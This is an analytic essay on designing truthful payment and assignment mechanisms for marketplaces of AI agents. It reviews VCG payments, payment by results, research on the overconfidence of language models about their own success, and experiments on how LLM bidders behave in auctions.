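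The second report is the weak point because it doesn't affect the payment of the person who makes it. A buyer who gained 100 has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, and if she carelessly reports a gain of zero, A's operator loses money. Participants may also misjudge their own gains. Ramchurn and colleagues avoid the second round because in their setting everyone can see which tasks succeeded, and agents don't care who else gets the work.

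Bergemann and colleagues replace the second report with data that the platform gathers after the assignment, such as clicks on an advertisement. Their payments are ex-post truthful if the data fully reveal the unknown facts. Noisy data can also be enough if the errors average out to zero and each participant's gain is proportional to the quantity being measured. A platform could therefore base payments on an imperfect test of an agent's work, as long as the test was right on average and the operator was indifferent to risk. If the errors don't average out but shrink as the data accumulate, the remaining gain from lying shrinks too.

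### Effort the platform can't see

An agent's chance of success depends partly on its operator, who can save money by choosing a cheaper model, allowing less computing time or skipping a human review. Payment by results discourages these savings when they would cost the buyer more than they save the operator.

Suppose A's operator could save 6 by skipping a review, but this would cut A's chance of success from 90% to 80%. If the fee were paid in advance, the operator would gain by skipping the review. Under payment by results, the operator is 100 better off after a success than after a failure, so skipping the review would cost it 10 on average to save 6, and it keeps the review. It also has no reason to accept the task and then not attempt it, since it would be certain to pay 50. Porter and colleagues find that many of their results hold even when agents can fail on purpose.

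They could not extend this result to dependent tasks, where an agent that fails early can avoid the cost of later work. Zhang and de Weerdt study this case in *Creating incentives to prevent intentional execution failures*. In their example, one agent values a goal at 10 and has to spend 8 on the first step, and a second agent can do the last step at a cost of 1. VCG pays the second agent 2 based on the plan, so it earns 1 by doing its part and 2 by doing nothing. The platform can remove this temptation by waiting to see the result before it pays. However, Zhang and de Weerdt state that no efficient mechanism can be dominant-strategy truthful in this setting, even if monitoring always identifies the agent that failed. Their short paper omits the proof.

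Zhang and de Weerdt's own mechanism is ex-post truthful. If an agent fails, the mechanism charges it at least as much as it could have gained, and compensates the others so that no honest participant loses money. But the platform can't tell a deliberate failure from an accident. Agent A fails one time in ten despite its best efforts, so a penalty designed for deliberate failure could drive its operator out of the market. Zhang and de Weerdt leave open how to handle both kinds of failure at once.

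### Operators that can't pay after a failure

Payment by results depends on fines for failure. Net of A's costs, its operator earns 20 after a success and loses 80 after a failure. In the checkout example, Alder's operator would have to pay $650 after a failure, on a job that earns it an average of $50. A small operator may not have the money, and one that can abandon its account may not pay.

Without the fine, lying becomes profitable again. If B's operator claims certain success, B wins the task and receives 40 if it succeeds. If the operator leaves without paying the fine after a failure, it earns 0.7 × 40 − 20 = 8 on average, compared with zero for an honest report. A's operator also loses its incentive to do the review. Without the fine, a success is worth only 50 more to it than a failure, so skipping the review costs it 5 on average and saves 6.

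Economists call this problem limited liability, meaning that an operator can't lose more than it has put in. A platform has several ways to deal with it, each with a drawback:

- It can collect the possible fine as a deposit before the work starts. This restores the incentives, but A's operator needs 50 in cash to get the job, and a good agent with a poor owner may lose to a worse one.
- It can pay operators enough in advance to cover any fine. To preserve honesty, it has to pay this money to losers as well as winners. In the example, A's operator would receive 50 and B's 60 on top of the usual payments. The platform would then pay out 150 on average for work with an expected value of 90. Porter and colleagues reject a similar top-up as unacceptably expensive.
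- It can post a fee that is due only on success. No fine is needed and operators have no reason to lie, but the platform learns little. With a fee of 50, A and B would each earn 15 on average, so both would accept, and the platform wouldn't know which was better.

The platform can do much better if it can verify costs after the work. Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen developed this approach in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2001) for scheduling jobs on machines, where the platform can observe how long each job took. Porter and colleagues adapt it to agents that can fail. The platform reimburses the winner's actual cost and gives every participant a small share of the welfare that the work produced.

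With a 10% share, A's operator gets back its 30 plus a bonus of 7 after a success. After a failure, the platform deducts 3 from the reimbursement, but the operator never has to pay a fine. The expected bonus is 6 for each operator. If B's operator lied to win the task, its expected bonus would fall to 5. The buyer keeps 48 on average, and could keep nearly the full 60 if the shares were smaller. This mechanism is ex-post truthful even for dependent tasks. Zhang and de Weerdt note that the platform could achieve dominant-strategy truthfulness if it could verify every participant's private information.

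The small bonus also means that lying costs little. With a 1% share, B's operator would lose only 0.1, and would gain far more by adding 1 to its bill. The platform therefore has to measure costs very accurately, and metering an agent's computing time captures only part of those costs.

### Honest reports that are wrong

A truthful mechanism gives operators a reason to report what they believe, but their beliefs may be wrong. Suppose B's operator sincerely thinks B has a 90% chance of success when the true chance is 70%. B's score rises to 70, so B wins the task from A, and its operator loses 10 on average. As long as the operator can pay, the buyer gains 60 instead of 50, but total welfare falls by 10 because the wrong agent does the work. Since the platform picks the highest score, it tends to pick agents whose operators overestimate them.

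An operator that asks its agent how likely it is to succeed will usually get too high a figure. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave three language models descriptions of tasks that involve running commands on a computer, and asked each model to estimate its chance of success before taking any action. The models then made 32 attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 is a large model with publicly available weights, while Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B are small enough to run on a consumer device. Each average prediction in the table is the model's actual success rate plus the overconfidence the study found.

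| Model | Task set | Average prediction | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite (100 tasks) | 86% | 73% |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 80% | 42% |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63% | 22% |

The three models exaggerate by different amounts, so a platform that relies on their predictions can rank them incorrectly. Qwen3.5-9B predicts more success than Tmax-9B on both task sets but achieves less, so at equal costs a platform using these average predictions would choose the worse agent. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

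Suvarna and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, which average the squared error of the predictions, so lower is better. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. A model that predicted 50% for every task would have scored 0.25 or better. Even GLM-5.2 would have done slightly better by predicting its average success rate of 73% for every task.

Leading commercial models from late 2025 were also overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 difficult software tasks. The models succeeded on 35%, 22% and 27%, respectively. A second copy of each model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success at different stages. Before any attempt, Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%. When the copies reviewed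 finished work, their estimates averaged 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The platform also needs to know which tasks suit an agent. This is commonly measured by AUROC, the probability that the agent gave a higher estimate to a task it completes than to one it fails. Random guessing gives 0.5. For estimates made before an attempt, Kaddour and colleagues found values of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. With only 100 tasks, even the two higher figures are barely distinguishable from guessing. The three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. Asking several agents about the same task may therefore give a platform false reassurance.

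Agents may do better in simpler settings. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) includes results for older Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. In the first steps of an attempt, the models' confidence distinguished easier tasks from harder ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.83. Before the first step, their confidence did not predict which attempts at the same task would succeed. For a capability report, distinguishing between tasks matters more, since the agent reports its average chance of success and can't be expected to foresee luck.

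Having money at stake does not by itself correct a model's estimates of whether it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in sequence. A model could decline a contract, or accept it and earn $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. Each model could solve about half of its tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn $0.50 per contract. The models saw the results of their earlier contracts before deciding on the next one.

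The models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the contracts and earned more, although it hardly improved at telling which tasks it could do. This suggests that payment by results can influence a model's decisions, but that the operator has to find better estimates elsewhere. The experiment didn't allow the models to reason before they answered, but in a separate test on longer software tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models predicted their success no better than the others.

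An operator with records of past work can correct some of these errors. Kaddour and colleagues adjusted GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of finished work by fitting a curve from its stated confidence to its actual success rate. The average gap between the two fell from 42 percentage points to 1. This removes the general overconfidence but leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so it doesn't help if the estimates fail to separate the tasks the model will fail from those it will complete. To tell those tasks apart, the operator needs results from similar tasks, and must collect new ones whenever it changes the underlying model.

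## What VCG-based markets for AI agents guarantee

A platform can keep its own records of agents' past work instead of asking operators how good their agents are. *IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market that combines such records with VCG payments, and its abstract claims that the market "guarantees truthful capability reporting". The proof covers only the clients who buy the work, and it assumes that the agents are honest. Two other recent designs don't guarantee truthful capability reports from agents either. They also show that a buyer may gain by lying if the platform doesn't find the best assignment.

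### How IEMAS assigns requests

IEMAS sends clients' requests to language models run by independent providers. A trusted intermediary, the proxy hub, chooses an agent for each request and handles the payments. The design saves computation by reusing the intermediate results that a language model caches as it reads a conversation. Sending a follow-up question to the agent that answered the earlier one avoids processing the whole conversation from the beginning.

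The hub gathers requests into small batches and handles each batch in four steps.

1. It predicts the cost, delay and answer quality for every pairing of a request with an agent. To estimate how much of its cache an agent can reuse, the hub compares the new prompt with the last one the agent handled in that conversation. A separate statistical model for each agent combines this overlap with details such as the prompt's length and the agent's current load.
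2. It calculates the client's value for each pairing as δ × quality − (1 − δ) × delay, where δ is the weight the client gives to quality. Subtracting the predicted cost gives the pairing's welfare, w. The hub then finds the assignment with the highest total welfare that keeps every agent within its capacity.
3. It calculates each client's payment.
4. It sends out the requests, records the actual cost, delay and quality, and updates its predictions.

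For the second step, the hub uses min-cost max-flow, which treats requests as units flowing through a network of agents, with each agent's capacity limiting the flow through it. Welfare counts as negative cost, so the hub looks for a minimum-cost flow. Because the capacities are whole numbers, at least one such flow doesn't split any request between agents. The hub can therefore find an exactly optimal assignment quickly.

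If client j's request goes to agent i, the client pays

pⱼ = W(C∖{j}) − (W(C) − wᵢⱼ) + cᵢⱼ,

where C is the batch of requests, W is the highest total welfare the hub can reach for a set of requests, and cᵢⱼ is the predicted cost. The last term covers the agent's cost. The other terms add up to what the remaining clients lose because j takes up an agent's time.

Suppose a fast agent has a cost of 2 and a slow agent has a cost of 1, and each can take one request.

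| | Value of the fast agent's answer | Value of the slow agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Client 2 | 7 | 5 |

The hub gives client 1 the fast agent and client 2 the slow one, for a total welfare of 8 + 4 = 12. Without client 1, client 2 would have had the fast agent and a welfare of 5 instead of 4. Client 1 therefore pays 3: 2 to cover the agent's cost and 1 for displacing client 2. Client 2 displaces nobody and pays only its agent's cost of 1. If client 1 claimed to value the fast agent's answer at only 7, it would get the slow agent and pay 1, and its gain would fall from 7 to 5.

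Liu and colleagues compared IEMAS with four existing routers and with random assignment, using small open models and three question sets: CoQA (conversations), QuAC (long contexts) and HotpotQA (reasoning in several steps). They measured delay as the time until the first piece of the answer arrived.

| Question set | Cost, IEMAS | Cost, cheapest alternative | Delay, IEMAS | Delay, fastest alternative |
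|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 6.9 | 9.5 | 355 ms | 342 ms |
| QuAC | 15.9 | 15.4 | 162 ms | 189 ms |
| HotpotQA | 28.7 | 34.2 | 284 ms | 372 ms |

IEMAS does well on most of these measures, but by less than the figures in the abstract suggest. Its 35% cost saving on CoQA is relative to the second-cheapest of the other routers, and its saving over the cheapest is 27%. The claim that delays are up to 2.9 times shorter matches the comparison with the slowest router on QuAC, where random assignment took only 17% longer than IEMAS. The savings come largely from better use of the cache, with a hit rate of 80% on CoQA against 53% for the next-best router. No agent misreported in these runs, so they don't test whether the payments discourage misreporting.

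### Costs that an operator could inflate

The theorem on truthfulness in *IEMAS* begins with the words "Assuming truthful agents". Under that assumption, it follows from the standard VCG argument that clients can't gain by misstating their values. Operators make no report about quality, because the hub predicts it. Liu and colleagues justify treating the agents' costs as honest by pointing out that the hub calculates them openly, with this formula:

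cost = π_miss × (prompt tokens − cached tokens) + π_hit × cached tokens + π_out × output tokens.

Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and each π is a price per token. The formula gives the amount the agent charges, which may be more than the work costs its operator. Liu and colleagues do not say who sets the prices. An operator that sets its own prices has the same reason to inflate them as Alder's operator had in the checkout example, because the hub pays the agent the calculated cost.

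The hub could set one price list for all agents. Operators could then no longer inflate their prices, but the hub would lose information about which agents have low costs, and agents whose costs exceed the listed prices would leave.

Even with fixed prices, an operator could misreport the token counts, which come from the agent's own server. Suppose the prices per thousand tokens are 1 for new prompt text, 0.1 for cached text and 4 for output. A prompt of 4,000 tokens, 3,200 of them cached, with an answer of 200 tokens should cost 1.92. If the server reports no cached tokens, the cost rises to 4.80. Even when the prompt overlaps heavily with the last one, the hub's software accepts such a report as a sign that the server has cleared its cache, and deletes its own record. The hub could recount the tokens in the prompt and the answer, since both pass through it, but it can't look inside the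 cache.

Quality raises a similar problem. In the tests, the hub judged answers against reference answers from the question sets, which real clients rarely have. An operator could also build a good record, switch to a cheaper model and keep taking requests based on the old predictions until the hub updated them. Because the hub calculates the client's payment before the agent starts, a bad answer doesn't immediately cost the operator money, as it would under payment by results.

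Liu and colleagues mention that the hub could make matching VCG payments to agents "when needed". These would remove the reason to inflate prices, but they would undo the paper's result that the clients' payments always cover the agents' costs. In the example, VCG would pay the fast agent 9 and the slow one 5, while the two clients pay only 4 in total. The hub would lose 10, which is an example of the deficit that arises when both sides need VCG payments.

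Liu and colleagues also simulated bidders that always told the truth, bid too high, bid too low or varied their bids at random. The honest bidders earned the most over 100 rounds, and the paper presents this as an empirical demonstration that honesty is a dominant strategy. But trying three kinds of misreport without finding a counterexample can't prove dominance. The test also appears to vary the bids of the serving agents, whom the theorem assumes to be honest.

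### Why an approximate assignment invites lies

The guarantee for clients depends on the platform finding the exact best assignment. Suppose two machines can each run one job at a time. Agent X wants the first machine and agent Z wants the second, and each values its job at 6. Agent Y needs both machines and values its job at 8. The best choice is to serve X and Z, for a total value of 12. A greedy platform, which accepts the highest report first and then whatever still fits, serves Y, for a total value of 8.

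Now suppose the platform charges VCG payments but uses the greedy rule to work out every assignment. If X reports honestly, it gets nothing. If X reports 9, the platform accepts X, finds that Y no longer fits, and accepts Z. The others would have had 8 without X and now have 6, so X pays 2 and gains 4 by lying.

The VCG payment still makes X want the highest total welfare, but the proof fails at its last step because an honest report no longer leads the platform to that total. X's lie happens to help everyone except Y, but X has to know the other reports to choose it, so X must again guess what the others will report. If Y's value were 13, X could win only by reporting more than 13, and would then pay 7 for something worth 6.

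IEMAS avoids this problem within each hub because its matching is exact. But Liu and colleagues split large markets between several hubs, each handling a type of task, to save computing time. In a test with 100 agents and 200 tasks, the split reduced welfare only slightly. However, a client that could get its request classified differently might find a hub with less competition, and the theorem doesn't cover that kind of lie.

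### Networks on which greedy assignment is safe

*Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) models AI agents that buy services sharing computing capacity on devices, local servers and cloud machines. It gives two conditions that together ensure a greedy rule always finds the best assignment. The first is that each task needs only one service. The second is that, for any two machines, the list of services that depend on one either contains the other machine's list, is contained in it, or has no services in common with it. The capacity limits then form a structure called a polymatroid. The example with X, Y and Z breaks the second condition, because Y's service is on both machines' lists while X's and Z's are on one each.

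Lovén and colleagues simulated two networks that met the condition and a third made by adding a single link to one of them, so that two lists overlapped. Under heavy load, the greedy rule missed the best assignment in 14.7% of rounds on the third network and in none on the other two. In the worst of 2,000 rounds, it still achieved 95.3% of the possible value.

This small loss was enough to make lying profitable. Lovén and colleagues searched for profitable lies under VCG payments at 20 combinations of market size and capacity. On the two networks that met the condition, the largest gain was below 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. On the third, agents could gain by lying at the 13 combinations where the greedy rule was inexact, but not at the seven where it was exact. With 90 agents and full capacity, the largest gain averaged 0.151 over ten runs and reached 0.364. For comparison, each task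 served on that network under heavy load was worth roughly 0.6. The search tried only a limited set of false reports, so larger gains may exist.

The search included what Lovén and colleagues call joint misreports, in which one agent changes its reports for several of its own tasks together. VCG payments make these misreports unprofitable if the assignment is exact, because the platform removes the agent with all its tasks when it calculates the payment. Lovén and colleagues state that the guarantee does not extend to coalitions of different agents.

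An exact solver would also remove the shortfall on the third network. Lovén and colleagues had to compute the best assignment in each round to measure the shortfall, so a platform of this size could simply use that assignment. For arbitrary networks, the problem can become too hard to solve exactly, so they propose intermediaries that reserve capacity and offer it in simpler bundles for which the greedy rule is exact. On the third network, the intermediaries removed the shortfall but reduced the number of tasks served per round from about 92 to about 74.

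The intermediaries work because they rule out some assignments before anyone reports, leaving a set in which the platform can find the best one. *Quantized VCG Mechanisms for Polymatroid Environments* (2019) applies a similar idea to a divisible resource, which the platform splits into equal units and allocates only in whole units. This may exclude a better division, but the platform still finds the best one allowed, and truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy. A platform that needs to approximate can therefore protect truthfulness by limiting the options in advance, rather than risk it by searching all of them imperfectly.

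Constraints unrelated to prices can also make the greedy rule inexact. When Lovén and colleagues imposed a joint budget on two services in different administrative areas, the greedy rule missed the best assignment in 14.4% of rounds on a network where it had always found the best one without that budget. A platform that adds such a constraint for legal reasons may give its users an incentive to lie.

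Most of the performance results in the same study come from a different mechanism, which is not truthful. Its prices adjust over several rounds to balance demand and capacity. Lovén and colleagues found that agents could manipulate this market even on a network that met the condition, usually by overstating their values by 10% to 30%. The share of runs in which an agent could profit by lying rose from 4% at full capacity to 94% at a tenth of capacity.

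### Fines for lying

A platform that has to use an approximate assignment could fine participants for lying. *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement* (Shao, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) proposes such fines for software agents that trade electricity between households. Let α be the share of the best possible welfare that the platform always achieves, C a limit on how much any one household adds to welfare, and ρ the chance of detecting a lie. According to the paper, a participant can gain at most (1 − α)C by lying, so a fine above (1 − α)C/ρ makes honesty the better choice. With α at 0.9, C at 20 and ρ at 0.8, the fine would have to exceed 2.5.

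The limit is supported by a one-sentence argument and doesn't hold for approximate VCG in general. Suppose a data centre can serve either one agent that values the service at 10 or ten agents that value it at 9 each. To save time, the platform chooses the configuration with the highest single report. This always achieves at least a tenth of the best total value, so α is 0.1. If no agent can report more than 11, C is about 11, and the formula gives a limit of about 10 on the gain from a lie.

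With honest reports, the platform picks the first configuration. If one of the ten agents reports 11, the platform switches to the second. The other nine receive 81 in total, and the agent in the first configuration loses 10, so the VCG payment to the liar is 71. The liar's total gain is 80, eight times the supposed limit. The gain from lying never exceeds (1 − α) times the best possible total welfare, which is 81 here. In a large market, this limit can be far more than any one participant contributes, and the fine would have to be correspondingly large.

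Fines also require the platform to detect lies. In the model from Shao and colleagues, the platform compares each bid with the household's true valuation and ignores differences within a set tolerance. A platform that could observe an AI agent's true cost this well would have little need to ask for it. The tolerance also lets small lies go unfined, and these can change the winner when two reports are close.

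Shao and colleagues tested the fines on up to 12 simulated households, whose bids came from small neural networks trained by trial and error. With a fixed fine, more than 90% of bids were truthful within the tolerance when α was 0.8 or higher. At 0.6 or lower, the households learned to lie. Near the boundary, lying continued when the fine was halved and stopped when it was doubled. This is good evidence that learning agents respond to fines of the right size. But the simulation produced its approximate assignments by scaling back the best one, so it doesn't show how agents would exploit a shortcut like the greedy rule.

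### Whom each design trusts

The three designs differ in whom they allow to lie.

| Design | Who may lie | About what | Whom the design trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Clients | The value of an answer | Agents, their operators and the hub |
| Lovén and colleagues | Agents that buy services | The value of their tasks | Service providers, intermediaries and the platform |
| Shao and colleagues | Households that buy or sell electricity | The value or cost of electricity | The platform and its monitoring |

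None of these markets uses payments that reward operators for honestly reporting their agents' chances of success. The results-based payments of Porter and colleagues do, but they require an outcome that everyone can observe and operators who can pay after a failure. A platform could combine these payments with exact matching like that used in IEMAS, but it would have to fund the deficit if clients could lie too.

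Sun and colleagues find similar gaps in existing systems. They compare older academic designs with 12 systems and standards, including job escrows, payment standards and marketplaces such as Fetch.ai and SingularityNET.

The available evidence of capability mostly describes past behaviour. TRAVOS, an academic reputation system from 2006, estimates an agent's reliability from its record and assumes that its behaviour stays the same. Sun and colleagues point out that nothing ties that estimate to the version of the agent now in service. The predictions in IEMAS have the same weakness. The attested evaluation described earlier comes closer to tying evidence to the current version.

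The public records are also poor. Among the first 10,000 agents in the Ethereum registries described earlier, Sun and colleagues matched 980 pieces of feedback to 628 agents, and a single source had issued 645 of those pieces. The researchers could read 219 of the documents behind the feedback, which covered only 12 agents, and found no task or job identifier in the fields they checked. A platform can't calculate a success rate for a type of task from feedback that isn't linked to tasks.

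The current systems offer little assurance of truthful reporting either. The payment standard x402 lets sellers post prices, so buyers don't have to bid, but it doesn't show whether a seller is any good. Under certain conditions, Bittensor, a network that pays participants for machine-learning services, limits how much reward dishonest participants can take from honest ones, but Sun and colleagues note that this doesn't make truthful reporting the best strategy. Their workflow tests used known counterparties and a fixed public price, so no bidder had a chance to lie about its costs.

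No established limit was found on what a coalition could gain in Bittensor. Signatures, including those that require several parties, control who can authorize a payment but don't limit the profit from coordinated lies. In the four test configurations that involved subjective work, the tests neither confirmed nor refuted capability soundness or collusion resistance. The older academic designs do better, but they protect only against a single participant, who may use several identities or deviate in both its reports and its computations. They don't protect against separate operators who coordinate their lies.

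## How AI agents report when truth-telling is optimal

Under the assumptions of the VCG proof, honest reports earn an operator the most. This follows from the payment formula, so experiments with language models can't overturn it. Whether the operator's agent will report honestly depends on the model, the prompt and the description of the rules, and can only be tested by experiment.

### Bids in a second-price auction

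The simplest test is Vickrey's second-price auction, in which a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024, latest version September 2026) ran such auctions with five models in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. Each auction had three bidders running on the same model. Each bidder received the rules and its own value for a prize, drawn at random between $0 and $49. Its instructions were to maximize its expected profit and to write a plan of up to 100 words before bidding.

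The gap in the table is the average distance between a bidder's bid and value, as a percentage of the average value.

| Model | Bids | Average gap | Bids within 2% of value | Direction of the other bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87 | 0.2% | 99% | One bid, below value |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 3.0% | 74% | All below value |
| GPT-4o | 270 | 8.7% | 31% | 81% below value |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90 | 9.7% | 27% | 67% above value |
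| Llama-3-8B | 90 | 54.9% | 4% | 94% below value |

Most of the models that miss the best strategy bid too low, while people tend to bid too high. In the laboratory study that Shah and colleagues use for comparison, 67% of human bids were above the bidder's value and 6% were below it.

Small errors of this kind cost an operator little, because a low bid matters only if a rival's bid falls between it and the bidder's true value. Against two honest rivals with values from the same range, bidding 10% below value loses about 3% of the expected profit, while bidding 50% below loses half. GPT-4o's operator might never notice a problem, while Llama-3-8B's operator would be losing a lot of money. The seller also loses, because the second-highest bid, which sets the price, is usually too low.

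GPT-5-mini, from August 2025, is the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering. The other four date from 2024 or early 2025. GPT-5-mini's result is probably the better guide to current models, but it is based on 87 bids from one model.

GPT-4o's errors didn't shrink with experience. Shah and colleagues ran 15 rounds in which the bidders saw all earlier bids, prices and profits. The average gap was 12.8% in the first five rounds and 14.5% in the last five, a difference that could easily be chance.

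The bidders in these auctions knew their values exactly. When bidders instead saw only noisy estimates of a value that was the same for everyone, even GPT-5-mini made substantial errors. The most optimistic bidder tends to win such auctions, so bidders need to correct for their own optimism. GPT-4o didn't correct enough. In a second-price auction, the winner gained $1.30 on average with four bidders but lost $2.82 with six. Several agents estimating the difficulty of the same task have a similar problem, and VCG payments don't solve it, because the assumption of private values doesn't hold.

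### Honesty by calculation or by habit

An agent may bid its value because it has worked out that this earns the most, or because it is repeating a number from the prompt. Either way, it gets a perfect score in a second-price auction. A researcher can tell the two apart only by changing the rules so that repeating the number is a mistake.

A first-price auction rewards bidding below one's value, because the winner pays its own bid and earns nothing by bidding its full value. With three bidders and evenly spread values, the equilibrium strategy is to bid two thirds of one's value. All 87 of GPT-5-mini's bids were within 2% of that amount, so it seems to respond to the payment rule.

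GPT-4o also adjusted its bids to the auction format, but not enough. It bid too low in the second-price auction, where truthful bidding is optimal, and too high in the first-price auction. The gaps that Shah and colleagues report imply that its average bid was at least 91% of the average value in the second-price auction and at most about 85% in the first-price auction.

Albayaydh and Zhao tested only an auction in which honesty is optimal. They ran 30 trials with each of two models, with three bidders who valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The winning llama-4-scout agent bid exactly 90 every time. The winning llama-3.1-8b-instant agent did so in only one trial (3.3%), and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100. Yet the bidder with the highest value won all 60 auctions.

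The contrast between 100% and 3.3% exaggerates the difference, because a bid of 89 counts as untruthful when the agent's value is 90. The smaller model's bids averaged only 0.93 below its value, with a standard deviation of 5.43. If the other two agents bid honestly, the agent wins with any bid above 65, pays 65 and earns a profit of 25, so it has no reason to bid 90 rather than 80.

Efficient allocations also reveal little about the losing bids, which the truthfulness scores leave out. If the agent with a value of 65 had bid 50, the right bidder would still have won, but the seller would have received 15 less. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that monitoring efficiency alone would have missed the difference between the two models. A platform that checks only whether the best agent got each task would miss such differences too.

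Llama-4-scout's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. All thirty trials had the same winning value, so they show only that the model answers one question consistently. Without a first-price comparison, the trials can't show why it does. In the first run, the researchers' software read the first number in the response, instead of the last, as the bid, which made llama-4-scout seem less truthful. The researchers corrected the error and repeated the experiment.

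Markets without payments offer another comparison. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, studied markets that pair participants according to the rankings they report, presented to the models as hiring, high-school admissions or nursery places. They compared free negotiation with several formal mechanisms, including these three:

- Deferred acceptance has applicants apply in order of preference, while each employer or school provisionally keeps the best applicant so far. Applicants can't gain by misreporting their rankings.
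- Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance gives some applicants better matches than the basic version, but a false ranking can sometimes pay.
- Top trading cycles lets participants exchange places in rings so that each gets the best option still available. Honest ranking is again a dominant strategy.

The formal mechanisms generally produced more stable and efficient matches than free negotiation. Under both versions of deferred acceptance, the models reported their rankings truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments. However, the models were not always more truthful under top trading cycles than under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, even though lying can help an agent only under the latter.

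If the agents had been honest only because honesty was optimal, top trading cycles should have elicited the truth at least as often. The models may rank their options as asked without looking for a profitable lie, or profitable lies may be too hard to find. In either case, a mechanism's formal truthfulness did not reliably predict how often the agents told the truth. Habitual honesty helps a platform, but an operator who finds a profitable lie can write it into the agent's prompt.

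### The same rule, described differently

An ascending clock auction gives bidders nearly the same incentives as a sealed second-price auction. The price rises in steps, each bidder says whether it will stay, and the last one left pays the price at which its final rival dropped out. An honest bidder stays until the price reaches what the item is worth to it. In a task market, the fee would start high and fall until only one agent was still willing to do the work.

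The economist Shengwu Li calls such rules obviously strategy-proof. At each step, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing from honesty at that point. The bidder can therefore see that honesty is optimal without working out what everyone else might do.

Shah and colleagues found that GPT-4o bid much closer to its true value in clock auctions than in sealed-bid auctions. When the bidders' values shared a common part, the average gap between its bid and its value fell from 10.7% to 0.8%. The clock figure covers only bidders that dropped out, since the winner never reveals its limit. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved in the versions that produced enough data.

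GPT-5-mini stated the best strategy correctly but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so it produced no usable bids and could not have taken part in a platform's auction.

Shah and colleagues then kept the sealed bids and changed only the description of the auction. In the new prompt, they told each bidder to think of its bid as the price at which it would automatically drop out as the clock price rose.

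| Model | Average gap, usual description | Average gap, clock description | Bids within 2% of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 6.2% | 28% → 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.1% | 7.1% | 28% → 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 9.3% | 62% → 37% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.3% | 13.5% | 6% → 22% |

The new description roughly halved the errors of GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, it mostly replaced bids that were too high with bids that were slightly too low. Gemini 2.0 Flash got worse, and its average gap between bid and value nearly doubled. Shah and colleagues attribute this exception to Gemini already bidding close to its value, which left little room to improve. That would explain a lack of change, but not the larger gap.

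A platform therefore can't assume that a description that helps one model will help another. It would have to test its instructions on the models operators use, and retest them when those models change. Running a real clock auction looks more promising than describing one, provided the agents can follow the procedure to the end.

### Does VCG fail when preferences depend on the prompt?

If wording can change a model's bid, it may also change what the model appears to want. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), presents a theorem that VCG fails for language-model agents for this reason. According to the theorem, if at least two agents have preferences that depend on their prompts, then for some choice of prompts, truth-telling is not a dominant strategy for at least one agent.

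The proof goes as follows.

1. Take an agent that prefers plan P to plan Q under one prompt, and Q to P under another.
2. Choose the other participants' values so that the platform selects P if the agent reports its values from the first prompt, and Q if it reports those from the second.
3. Give the agent the first prompt, but let it report the values from the second.
4. Show that the change in its payment is worth more than what it loses by getting Q.

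The fourth step has a sign error. Guo uses the standard formula for the VCG payment to a participant but treats the result as an amount the participant pays, so an agent that harms the others receives money for it.

Suppose the agent's actual prompt makes P worth 10 to it and Q worth 6, while a second prompt would make P worth nothing and Q worth 12. The others together value P at 15 and Q at 10, so they would choose P without the agent. If the agent reports the values from its actual prompt, the platform selects P and no one pays anything. If it reports the values from the second prompt, the platform selects Q and the others' combined value falls by 5.

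| Report | Plan selected | Agent's gain with Guo's sign | Agent's gain under VCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, from the first prompt | P | 10 | 10 |
| False, from the second prompt | Q | 11 | 1 |

Under VCG, the agent has to pay the 5 that the others lose because of its lie, so lying leaves it 9 worse off. With the correct sign, the general proof applies, so whatever the numbers, the agent loses exactly the amount by which its lie lowers total welfare.

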